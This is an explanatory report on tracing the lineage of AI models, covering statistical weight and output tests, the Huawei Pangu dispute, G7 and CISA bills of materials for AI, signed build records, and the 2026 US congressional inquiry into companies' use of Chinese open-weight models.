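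Their test relies on the order of the hidden units in a model's layers. There are thousands of these units, and each carries out a small calculation. Their order does not affect the model's answers, which stay the same if two units are swapped along with their connections. When two companies train models from separate random weights, there is no reason for the fifth unit in one to resemble the fifth unit in the other. In a fine-tuned copy, however, most units stay in their original positions and remain recognisable.

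The test has four steps:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, using each unit only once and making the pairs as similar as possible overall.
3. Measure how closely the order of the paired units agrees.
4. Calculate how likely it is that independent models would agree at least this well, then combine the results from all the layers.

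The probability in the last step is called a p-value. The pairing uses cosine similarity, but a shared average does little harm here because it raises the scores of all possible partners together, and the pairing depends on which partner scores highest.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). The p-values for the independent pairs were spread out, as expected when models are unrelated. For example, Llama 2 and its predecessor Llama, which Meta trained separately, had p-values of 0.60 and 0.25 on two versions of the test.

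The test still worked on Llemma, which was derived from Llama 2 by training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. By comparison, Pellmore fine-tuned its model on 300 million tokens.

Zhu's team also checked whether similar training could make independent models look related. They trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training with four tests, and only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

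Someone who copies a model can defeat this first test by shuffling the model's hidden units. The researchers therefore developed a second test that pairs the units twice, using two sets of weights that the copier would have to shuffle in the same way. If the two pairings agree, the models are probably related. This test still detected a descendant of Llama 2 when the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main processing layers with a newly trained one. It lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs looked like proper p-values.

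This second test can also identify which parts two models share, even when their architectures differ. The team used it to work out which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B when making the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. This would be useful in a case like Naver's, where a company trained most of its model but borrowed one component.

Neither test shows who copied whom. Two companies that separately fine-tuned the same public model would also get a tiny p-value. To accuse one of copying the other, you would need further evidence, such as release dates or training records.

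### Testing a model through its answers

These tests require both models' weights. Pellmore cannot get the weights of the translation model it rents, but it can send prompts and compare the answers.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for whether one model was derived from another. They send the same random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost every model would continue the same way. They then compare the suspect with several unrelated models, called controls.

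Nikolić and colleagues treat a model as derived from a suspected parent only if it agrees with the parent more often than with any control model, by a statistically significant margin. They set a stricter standard when there are more controls, because more comparisons create more opportunities for a false result. Suppose Pellmore's translation service agrees with the suspected parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts. That does not show the service is derived from the parent if other translation models agree with the service just as often. But if the closest of ten controls agrees on only 340, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

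Across more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. About 5–10% of the models it flagged were not derived from the suspected parent, and it missed 10–20% of the derived models. This is accurate enough to decide which suppliers to question, but not to accuse one in court. Precision would probably be lower in a group with few derived models, because false matches would make up a larger share of the flagged models. The largest models tested had only 4 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for much larger ones.

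The test's result depends heavily on the choice of controls. If Pellmore compared its translation service only with general chatbots, ordinary similarities between translation models might look like evidence of copying. A control that came from the same parent as the service could hide a real connection. Two medical models trained separately on similar textbooks might also agree unusually often. The test does not cover companies that deliberately change their model's answers to avoid detection.

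### Newer tests

Much of the work in 2026 has focused on making these tests easier to use. Bin Adil and Aamir note that Hugging Face lets developers name a base model but does not check the claim, and that more than 60% of its models have no documented parent. Their free tool, modelDNA, reads 100–300 MB of the 15 GB in a typical 7-billion-parameter model. It compares that sample with a database of well-known base models in about two minutes.

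In the main test, modelDNA identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons. The sample is small, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, so even a rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 2,900 false positives if someone compared each repository with one suspected parent. The tool gives no firm verdict when it calculates a probability between 50% and 90%.

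ModelDNA also fails in some documented cases. Upstage built its earlier model SOLAR-10.7B by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and ModelDNA reported no match because the layer counts differed.

Other researchers have extended both approaches:

- Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use weights alone to separate fine-tuned, compressed and trimmed descendants from independent and distilled models. On their benchmarks, which used small models such as GPT-2, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one.
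- *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also works from weights, and argues that earlier measures often cannot tell models apart because they reduce complex structures to simple scores.
- *TokenPrint* (2026) runs each model only 250 times and compares their outputs, so it can find similarities between models that share no weights. Its results are meant to suggest which pairs deserve closer study.
- *Stemma* (2026) tests a deployed model through its text answers alone, but the examiner needs fuller access to the suspected parent. It also assumes that the supplier is not trying to evade the test.

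### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A dispute in China had already shown how hard it can be to settle an accusation with one number. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, an anonymous group or person called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), calculates the standard deviation of the weights in every layer for four kinds of attention matrix, which a model uses to relate words to one another. For each kind, the values form a curve from the first layer to the last, which the paper adjusts for scale and compares with the same curve from another model. Pangu's and Qwen's curves had a correlation of 0.927. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated models in that analysis typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, while derived ones were above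 0.9.

The figure is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than Zhu's p-values. Correlation adjusts for the curves' averages, but it can still be high because most models' curves have a similar shape. If the weights in most models tend to vary more in later layers, for example, independent models will have similar curves. Each curve also has only one point per layer, while Zhu's test compares thousands of units within each layer. HonestAGI also examined 13 other models besides Pangu, which increased the chance of finding one close match by accident.

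According to zhangxinyue (2025), Huawei's published code also contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but as in the Korean cases, code can be reused without the weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that a former employee claimed Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reports that the lab also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Training on Ascend does not rule out copying, since a company can load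 existing weights onto any suitable chip.

HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers while the press was covering the dispute. Upstage's case ended sooner because the company showed outsiders its training records and the government had experts to review them.

### How retraining, merging and distillation affect the tests

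A company can change a copied model to improve it or to hide its origin. It can train the model further, merge its weights with those of other models, or distil it into a new model. Each method affects the detection tests differently.

| Test | Further training | Merging | Distillation | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | Stays high after light training but can fall after heavy training | Usually high if the merged models share a parent | No signal | Shuffling the units defeats it |
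| First test by Zhu and colleagues | Worked after 750 billion more tokens | Should still detect a shared parent | Treats the models as independent | Shuffling the units defeats it |
| Second test by Zhu and colleagues | Worked after one layer was replaced | Can locate shared parts | Treats the models as independent | Withstood the disguises they tried |
| Output test by Nikolić and colleagues | Weakens as the answers change | Depends on how far the answers still resemble the parent's | May flag the new model | Not designed for it |
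| modelDNA, by Bin Adil and Aamir | Found the parent of all 13 models | Can estimate the mixture | No signal | Shuffling or rotating the weights defeats three of its four measures |

Merging can be detected because most methods calculate each new weight as something close to a weighted average of the old ones. If 60% of a model comes from A and 40% from B, an analyst can estimate those percentages from a small sample of weights. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% for Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%. But the analyst has to know which models to consider, and the estimates will be misleading if the true parent is missing from the list.

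Distillation is the hardest case. If Pellmore's distilled assistant started from new random weights, tests on the weights would correctly classify it as independent of the larger model. An output test might detect that the two behave alike, but two models that learned from similar data might also behave alike. Strong similarity in the outputs with no similarity in the weights is therefore a reason to ask about distillation, but does not prove that it happened.

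A Korean team could satisfy the demand for newly initialised weights by starting with random ones, then train on answers from a Chinese model, a form of distillation. Much of its model's ability would then come from abroad. Ryu's demand for independently obtained data might exclude this, but the ministry's three criteria do not mention distillation.

### What training logs can prove

Training logs can help show whether a model was built from scratch because they record how it developed. The most useful entry is often the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with random weights predicts roughly at chance, so if it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its loss should start near the natural logarithm of 100,000, or about 11.5. A copied model that can already write would normally start much lower.

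Upstage's logs showed loss starting high and gradually falling while the model's scores on a common knowledge test rose. KoreaTechDesk reports that Kim compared the records, which covered three months, to a "parenting diary". A fine-tuned copy would not normally produce logs like these.

However, the company being investigated writes its own training log, so it could invent the numbers, or train a small model and present its real log as the history of a different one. Checkpoints make such fraud harder. An examiner could use Zhu's tests to check that the early checkpoints are related to the finished model but not to the suspected parent. The examiner could also repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

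Outside records would also help. In Korea, the government supplied many of the chips, so it could check a team's account against the computing power the team had used. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint as it was made, which would make it difficult to replace one later. None of this would reveal distillation by itself, because a distilled model can start from random weights and have a normal loss curve. To detect distillation, the examiner would have to look at the training data and find out who or what wrote it.

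## Bills of materials for AI systems, 2025 to 2026

Lineage tests and training logs help most when somebody already suspects that a model is a copy. A bill of materials is meant to record a model's origin beforehand, so that customers can look it up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reported that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. This was the G7 cyber agencies' first guidance on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain. The guidance gives companies several places to record a model's ancestry, all of them optional.

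The agencies point out that AI systems are also software, so they expect a company to supply the usual SBOM information as well as the new elements. Many people call the result an AIBOM.

### Seven clusters of information

The G7 agencies define 50 elements, or pieces of information, and sort them into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Example from Pellmore's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
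| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, date and format, the tool that made it, and how the components relate | Pellmore's signature on the list |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its components and the flow of data between them | Customers' messages go to a rented translation service |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training, properties and limits | The fine-tuned language model |
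| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of data used at any stage of a model's life | Several years of support conversations, with personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to any hardware list | The library that loads the weights |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities | Staff must approve refunds |
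| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime | How often prompt injection succeeds in tests |

The agencies consider all the clusters equally important except the metadata, which describe the list itself. Some elements are defined much more precisely than others. The date and time of the list's last update should follow a set format, while "security controls" can range from encryption to physical protection.

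### How Pellmore would describe its language model

Suppose Pellmore licenses its assistant to other retailers and gives them an SBOM for AI. Call the base model Tarn-8B and its maker Tarnwell, both fictional. Pellmore could complete the 13 model elements for its fine-tuned version like this:

| Element | Pellmore's entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Pellmore Assistant |
| Identifier | A unique code from Pellmore's own register |
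| Version | 2.1 |
| Timestamp | 3 March 2026 |
| Producer | Tarnwell (original training); Pellmore (fine-tuning) |
| Description | Answers questions about repairs and refunds; unreliable on newly launched machines; fine-tuned from Tarn-8B |
| Hash value | The value computed from the weights file |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Properties | Transformer, the usual design for language models; 8 billion parameters |
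| Input-output properties | Text in, text out; the longest text it can handle |
| Training properties | General training by Tarnwell, then fine-tuning on example conversations |
| Licence | Link to Tarn-8B's licence; open-weight base model |
| External references | Links to both companies' model cards |

The base model's name belongs under the "model description" element, which covers a model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage. The agencies' examples of lineage include "models used for distillation or finetuning" and known derivatives. When Pellmore replaces this model with its smaller, distilled one, it should therefore name the large model as the source. These examples are clearer than the EU's documentation form, on which a company might write "N/A" for a distilled model.

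The "model producer" element can contain several names, and the agencies suggest including the companies involved in any stage of training. They do not ask what each company did, so Pellmore has added that information itself.

Pellmore can also record the connection in the metadata, using the "SBOM dependency relationship" element to show that one component includes another or is "largely derived" from it. A program can follow such links more easily than it can interpret a written description. However, the agencies seem to have had adapted software in mind, and they do not define "largely". A fine-tuned model probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a distilled one does, because it contains none of its parent's weights.

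The agencies tell authors to write "unknown" if they lack the model's version, its hash value, the system's version or the version of the tool that made the list. They give no such instruction for lineage. A company that leaves lineage out may have trained the model from scratch, may not know the parent model, or may prefer not to name it.

### What a buyer learns and what stays hidden

A retailer that receives this list learns that its new assistant depends on Tarnwell's work. It can look for reported flaws in Tarn-8B, read the original model card and check that the licence allows commercial use. The dataset entries show that Pellmore trained the model on customers' conversations, so the retailer might ask how Pellmore removed names and addresses.

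Pellmore's entries for the other models have more gaps. It can name the university laboratory that made its image encoder and repeat whatever the laboratory has disclosed. It can name the operator of the translation model it rents, but it must mark the hash as unknown because it has never held the weights.

Pellmore also cannot report what Tarnwell did not disclose. If Tarnwell trained Tarn-8B on a stronger model's answers, that should appear in Tarnwell's own list, where "dataset provenance" covers the methods used to create synthetic data. If Tarnwell left it out, Pellmore would unknowingly leave it out too. The retailer would also not learn of a backdoor that nobody had found.

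### How the G7 agencies wrote the document

A shorter paper first set out the purpose and possible contents of an SBOM for AI. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page from Germany's cyber agency, BSI, dates that paper to 12 June 2025. Experts from the G7 agencies worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. BSI and its Italian counterpart, ACN, led the work.

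The experts met online and in hybrid meetings and decided by consensus. They adjusted some of the original clusters, removed others and added new ones. Agencies from all seven countries published the result in collaboration with the European Commission, which can decide what an SBOM must contain under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The agencies state that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. But ANSSI, the French agency, called them "minimum requirements" in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), when it congratulated the Italians and Germans on the negotiations. It also expected the text to change as AI develops.

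The experts considered adding an element for an AI system's autonomy, meaning how far it makes decisions by itself. They agreed that autonomy mattered for security, since knowing it would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do. But they left the element out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety rules.

This gap is significant because a retailer would want to know whether Pellmore's assistant only suggests refunds or pays them itself, and would have to work that out from the entries on data flow and security controls. Eleven days earlier, the American, British and Canadian agencies had helped publish guidance on AI agents that was largely about limiting what such systems can do.

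### The general SBOM list of July 2026

On 29 July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced the American list from 2021. Seventeen other bodies co-authored it, including the German, French, Italian and Japanese agencies that had worked on the G7 document, but not the British one. CISA had published a draft in August 2025 and revised it after public comments.

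The list of data fields for a software bill of materials (SBOM) has grown from seven to 17. The new fields include the component's hash and licence, the author's signature, and the name of the tool that made the SBOM. In 2021, an SBOM needed to cover only the components that a product used directly. It should now also cover the components inside those components, with no fixed limit on depth.

Authors should also now state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld, and customers may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential details. This rule would be useful for lineage, but the July list has no lineage field.

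| | G7 list for AI, May 2026 | General list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Producers of one component | Several | Only one |
| Relationships between components | One includes the other, or largely derives from it | One needs the other in order to operate |
| Missing information | "Unknown", for four elements | Unknown or withheld, for every field |
| Elements for models and datasets | 23 | None |

CISA and its partners say the general list applies to AI software but may not capture all its components. They mention model cards and data cards as possible sources of further information and refer readers to the G7 document.

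Under the July list, whether Pellmore would have to mention Tarn-8B depends on how Pellmore fine-tuned it. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An assistant built this way needs the base model to run, so the base model is a dependency. Pellmore instead produced a complete new set of weights, so its assistant can run without Tarn-8B.

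Pellmore could still list the base model as a dependency, by analogy with copied code, which CISA and its partners say is better tracked that way. A less open company could leave the model out, arguing that a file of weights is only numbers and that an SBOM "may exclude non-code files". A buyer who wants to know about lineage should therefore ask for the G7 elements by name.

### What hashes and signatures prove

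A bill of materials is easy to forge if nobody signs it. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, warn that an attacker could replace an unsigned list or add a malicious component to it without anyone noticing. A digital signature prevents this in three steps:

1. Pellmore's software computes a hash of the finished list.
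2. It combines the hash with Pellmore's private key, a secret number, to produce the signature.
3. The buyer's software computes the hash again and uses Pellmore's public key to check that the signature matches.

The signature check on a bill of materials fails if anyone has changed a single character. A company can sign a weights file in the same way. If the signed bill of materials contains the hash of the weights, the buyer can confirm that it describes the file they received.

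Neither the hash nor the signature shows whether the list is true. Both would be valid even if Tarnwell had secretly copied another company's weights, trained them a little further and written "trained from scratch" in its list, because Tarnwell would still have published that file and signed that statement. CISA and its partners say a signature shows who signed the data and that the data have not changed since, but accuracy and completeness need other checks.

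A hash cannot reveal the parent either. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, so the hashes of Tarn-8B and Pellmore's fine-tuned version look unrelated. An examiner would have to compare the weights themselves, as the lineage tests do.

### Signed build records

A signed build record goes further by documenting how a file was made. It contains a description of each step and the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. If the output of one step has the same hash as the input of the next, the records form a chain. Safronov and colleagues designed their TAIBOM system around such a chain, with signed entries for the training data, code, settings and weights. They caution that "trusted" in their system does not necessarily mean "secure".

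A dishonest developer could still sign a false record of its own work. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a neutral platform do the training. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but cannot run its own code on the platform. The platform trains the model in isolation, computes hashes of the inputs and outputs, and signs the build record and the bill of materials with its own key.

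Producing the bill of materials added little time. In the longest test, training took an average of 231 seconds and the bill of materials took 0.38 seconds.

The main drawback is that developers can run only approved types of training. The prototype supports only classification and regression on images and tables, in TensorFlow, so Pellmore could not have used it to fine-tune a language model. Developers who want custom code or a new method would have to wait for the platform's operator to add it.

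| Evidence | What it shows | What can still be false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the maker described | Everything the maker said about it |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file or list | The statements in the list |
| Build record signed by the developer | The developer vouches for particular inputs and outputs | The record itself |
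| Build record signed by a neutral platform | The platform used those inputs to produce that output | The earlier history of the inputs |

The last limit matters most for tracing a model's ancestry. Tarnwell could copy and alter another company's weights on its own computers, then upload the result to the platform as its starting model. The platform would correctly record the file's hash but not its origin. Vandendriessche and colleagues want future versions to link the records of successive models into a full lineage. This would work only if every company in the chain used such a platform.

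The platform also checks only whether a dataset has a valid structure, so poisoned examples in the right format would pass, as would a text dataset made up of another model's answers.

### Tools that write the lists

Few companies will fill in 50 elements by hand for each new version, so the quality of these lists will depend heavily on software. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers all 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, each run through a free generator from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool writes a list from the model's page and scores its completeness out of 100.

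The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The score is the sum of five parts, each multiplied by a weight:

- required fields: 100% of 20 points = 20.0
- metadata: 40% of 20 points = 8.0
- basic details of the model: 81.75% of 20 points = 16.4
- model card information: 19.51% of 30 points = 5.9
- links to outside sources: 68.02% of 10 points = 6.8

These add up to about 57 points, and penalties for missing important fields account for the rest of the difference. The 20 points for required fields barely measure openness, because they cover things like the list's format and serial number, which the tool fills in itself.

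Details that a buyer would care about were much rarer. A licence appeared in 73.14% of the lists, a dataset in 39.35%, the model's technical limitations in 16.74% and an assessment of safety risks in 9.76%. Almost every list had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than a placeholder.

The generator probably caused some of the missing information. None of the 97,940 lists included an intended use, although this is a standard heading in model cards, which suggests that the generator failed to pick it up. The study's results therefore reflect both the documentation and the generator. Erfan and colleagues did not include the base model among the fields they counted.

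In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) used a language model to try to fill gaps of this kind. Their tool copies facts such as training settings directly from a developer's records, then uses the language model to write the descriptive entries from the code and documentation. They tested it on eight open-source projects and rated 59% of the 124 resulting fields as perfect and 32% as good.

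The copied facts were all correct. The language model sometimes invented details or lost context from long files, and it had difficulty describing a model's limitations when the project's files did not mention them. The developers graded their own tool on a small sample, so 91% is an encouraging early result at most. An invented sentence about lineage would be worse than a blank, because a buyer would have no reason to question it.

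Radanliev and colleagues report that their generator matched known vulnerabilities to components with 96.2% precision and reduced manual oversight by 63%. These results come from a simulated secure research environment and a model that predicts cancer outcomes. They also cite evidence that existing SBOM generators often produce different lists from the same software, so Pellmore and a customer could scan the same assistant and get different component lists.

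### How many models have a recorded parent?

A generator can copy a base model's name only if the model's maker has given it, and most model pages on Hugging Face do not name one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models named a base model and 7.1% declared a training dataset. Erfan's team found a higher figure for datasets, 39.35%, largely because they excluded models that hardly anyone downloads.

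*TensorDex* (2026), which describes a way to store related models in less space, reports a similar figure for lineage. In March 2026, 25.8% of 2,751,212 repositories had tags showing their model family. These tags were more common among popular models, but 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads had none. Some tags are wrong because people copy them from other repositories or edit them carelessly.

A model with no parent tag may have been trained from scratch and have no parent to name. These studies cannot distinguish such models from undocumented copies, so they overstate the gap to some extent. Every buyer faces the same uncertainty, which makers could remove by writing "none" when they trained a model from scratch.

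Model cards fill some of the gaps, because makers can use them to name the parent model in ordinary text. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 67.04% of about two million models had a card, and half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words.

Researchers can infer some missing entries from a model's files. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence, and for how the maker had adapted an earlier model, were empty. Makers who adapt a model tend to remove general settings from its configuration file and add ones for the new task. The paper's method uses which settings appear in the file to help predict whether the maker fine-tuned, merged or compressed the earlier model.

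After the program filled in the missing information, the researchers could follow each adaptation in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. Fine-tuning was heavily under-reported. The share of licence patterns with a conflict, such as a commercial model derived from a non-commercial one, rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%.

These results are predictions, so some of the recovered chains will be wrong. Ajibode and colleagues also relied on parent-child links already on record, so they could infer what a maker had done to a known parent but could not identify a parent the maker had concealed.

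### The objections

Allan Friedman, who supports such lists and worked on SBOMs in several US government posts, called the G7 document a good one with the wrong title. "These aren't the minimum elements," he said in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, because companies can ignore all of them.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 elements in the G7 list instead of 50, and complain that some are too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. They also say that the G7 agencies built the list without the kind of broad input from industry, researchers and open-source developers that the US government used for its 2021 SBOM list. They suggest starting with nine details about each model, including a separate entry for lineage, and nine about each dataset.

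Others were more positive. Dmitry Raidman, whose company Cybeats makes SBOM tools, told CyberScoop that the guidance covered 80 to 90% of what was needed and provided a clear baseline where none had existed. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the guidance may become an important reference point for contracts and procurement. If a large retailer made the list a condition of buying Pellmore's assistant, Pellmore would have to fill it in to make the sale, whatever the guidance's legal status.

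Daniel Bardenstein, whose company Manifest Cyber also makes such tools, worried about how easily organisations could implement the guidance. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, explains that one list is not enough, because data, weights, code and settings keep changing. A company should produce new lists at several points in a model's life. The burden would be greatest for small companies, especially if each customer wanted a different format.

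The usual reply is automation. Vandendriessche's half-second figure supports this for facts that a computer can record during training, but automation helps much less with facts that nobody recorded. Naming the base model, at least, adds only a line.

Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a lighter duty. Companies would have to know what is in their products, record what they do not know, and answer customers' questions about particular components. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of software on similar terms. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that customers would rarely see the underlying records and would have to rely on the company's word. The US government dropped its form for software suppliers partly because it doubted the value of such statements.

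Secrecy is harder to overcome. Many makers of the largest commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the entries will often be empty for the models that most people use. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the empty entries and have companies mark them as "known unknowns". Buyers could then compare suppliers that disclose this information with those that don't, though this will have little effect if all the leading suppliers refuse.

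A list that looks complete can also create false confidence. Erfan and colleagues advise users not to assume that an AIBOM is complete just because it exists, and their placeholder descriptions show why. Even a complete list describes only what a system is made of. Raidman thought the G7 agencies had not adequately addressed what happens while a system is running. Friedman and Leiserson accept that no bill of materials can fully capture this and see that as a reason to use other safeguards as well, which seems right.

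Finally, people may never read the lists. The G7 agencies partly concede this, since they say an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and needs to feed into tools that scan for vulnerabilities. Software would do most of the reading, and it needs consistent names, which models still don't reliably have. A retailer searching for products built on Tarn-8B would find those whose suppliers had recorded the model under a standard identifier. The search might miss Pellmore's product if Pellmore had mentioned the model only in a written description, as "Tarn 8b" or "Tarnwell's small model".

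## The American debate over disclosing Chinese models, 2026

The G7's lineage entries are optional, and few companies had a strong reason to fill them in before customers and officials began asking where models came from. In the United States, these questions became political in 2026 because many of the open-weight models that American companies build on are Chinese.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, offers its own flagship model in it, called Composer 2. It built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a later congressional report, the connection "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes this passage and notes that the congressional report cites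 Anysphere's own technical report, which documents the connection.

Using Kimi as a base model was ordinary downstream development, much like Pellmore's. Critics objected to selling the result as a proprietary model without naming Kimi. A coding tool has access to its customers' source code, so their security staff have good reason to ask which model it uses.

California's training data law would not have required Anysphere to name the base model. Under the EU's AI Act, any such duty would depend on whether Anysphere had used more than a third as much computing power as went into the original model. Naver, by contrast, had at least named its borrowed encoders in its technical report before the Korean ministry judged it.

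### The House investigation

On 29 April 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino chairs the Committee on Homeland Security, and John Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They began with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, quoted in the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were "fast and cheap". The chairmen told Airbnb that companies adopting such models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state".

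Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar had softened their tone by July, when they wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash. They recognised in the letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), that Chinese models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise, and can free a company from relying on a few proprietary suppliers. They still wanted safeguards, but tailored to sensitive and high-risk uses.

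The chairmen published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. They based it on company documents, written answers, briefings and closed-door meetings with officials, researchers and industry. Bot Mutiny summarises what they found at the three companies:

| Company | Chinese models | Use | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day; a model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | US-based service providers run the models |
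| Anysphere | A Moonshot base model | Composer 2, inside Cursor | An outside developer identified the base model |
| DoorDash | 25 model families in "non-trivial" use | Various, including parts of larger systems | Replacing one of the models could take up to six months |

The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". In the part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, they do not accuse any of the companies of breaking a law.

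The committees' first finding is that companies already use Chinese models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model's weights without paying the developer or signing a contract with it. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so an investigator who looked only for payments and contracts would have missed their use of Chinese models.

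Even a company counting its own model use has to decide what to include. DoorDash defined a use as non-trivial if it cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. That threshold is a reasonable way to find large projects, but it could miss a small model that handles sensitive data.

The committees also report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the previous year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Downloads show that the models are popular, but they are a poor measure of how much companies use them, because one engineer can download a model ten times for testing, while a large company can serve all its customers from one copy.

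In a foreword published with the findings by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI could be a worse problem, because someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

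A renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, but DoorDash's experience suggests that it may be easier to replace. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. One company's estimate is limited evidence, especially as DoorDash has more engineers than most businesses, but it doesn't support a close comparison with the removal of Huawei's equipment.

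### "Know What Is Running"

The report sorts its recommendations into five groups, one of them headed "Know What Is Running". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) counts 12 recommendations. Two of them, a standard for model provenance and a bill of materials for AI, clearly fit that heading. The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

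The chairmen also recommend an American open-weight initiative to give companies a competitive alternative to Chinese models. They would ban Chinese models from the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure and from federal systems and contracts, with limited waivers for federal use.

A provenance standard would be useful mainly if it settled what counts as a Chinese-developed model. Composer 2 started from Chinese weights, but an American company trained it further. Another company might borrow only an image encoder, as Naver did, or train new weights on a Chinese model's answers. After the teams had built their models, the South Korean ministry had to decide which of these counted as foreign. American companies would face the same uncertainty if Congress passed a ban before anyone had agreed on a definition.

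None of the 12 recommendations binds anyone unless Congress or an agency acts on it.

### The proposal to post Chinese models on company websites

In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a narrower measure, which would require American companies to disclose publicly that they used Chinese AI models. A company like Airbnb would have to post the information on its website. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the plan (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026).

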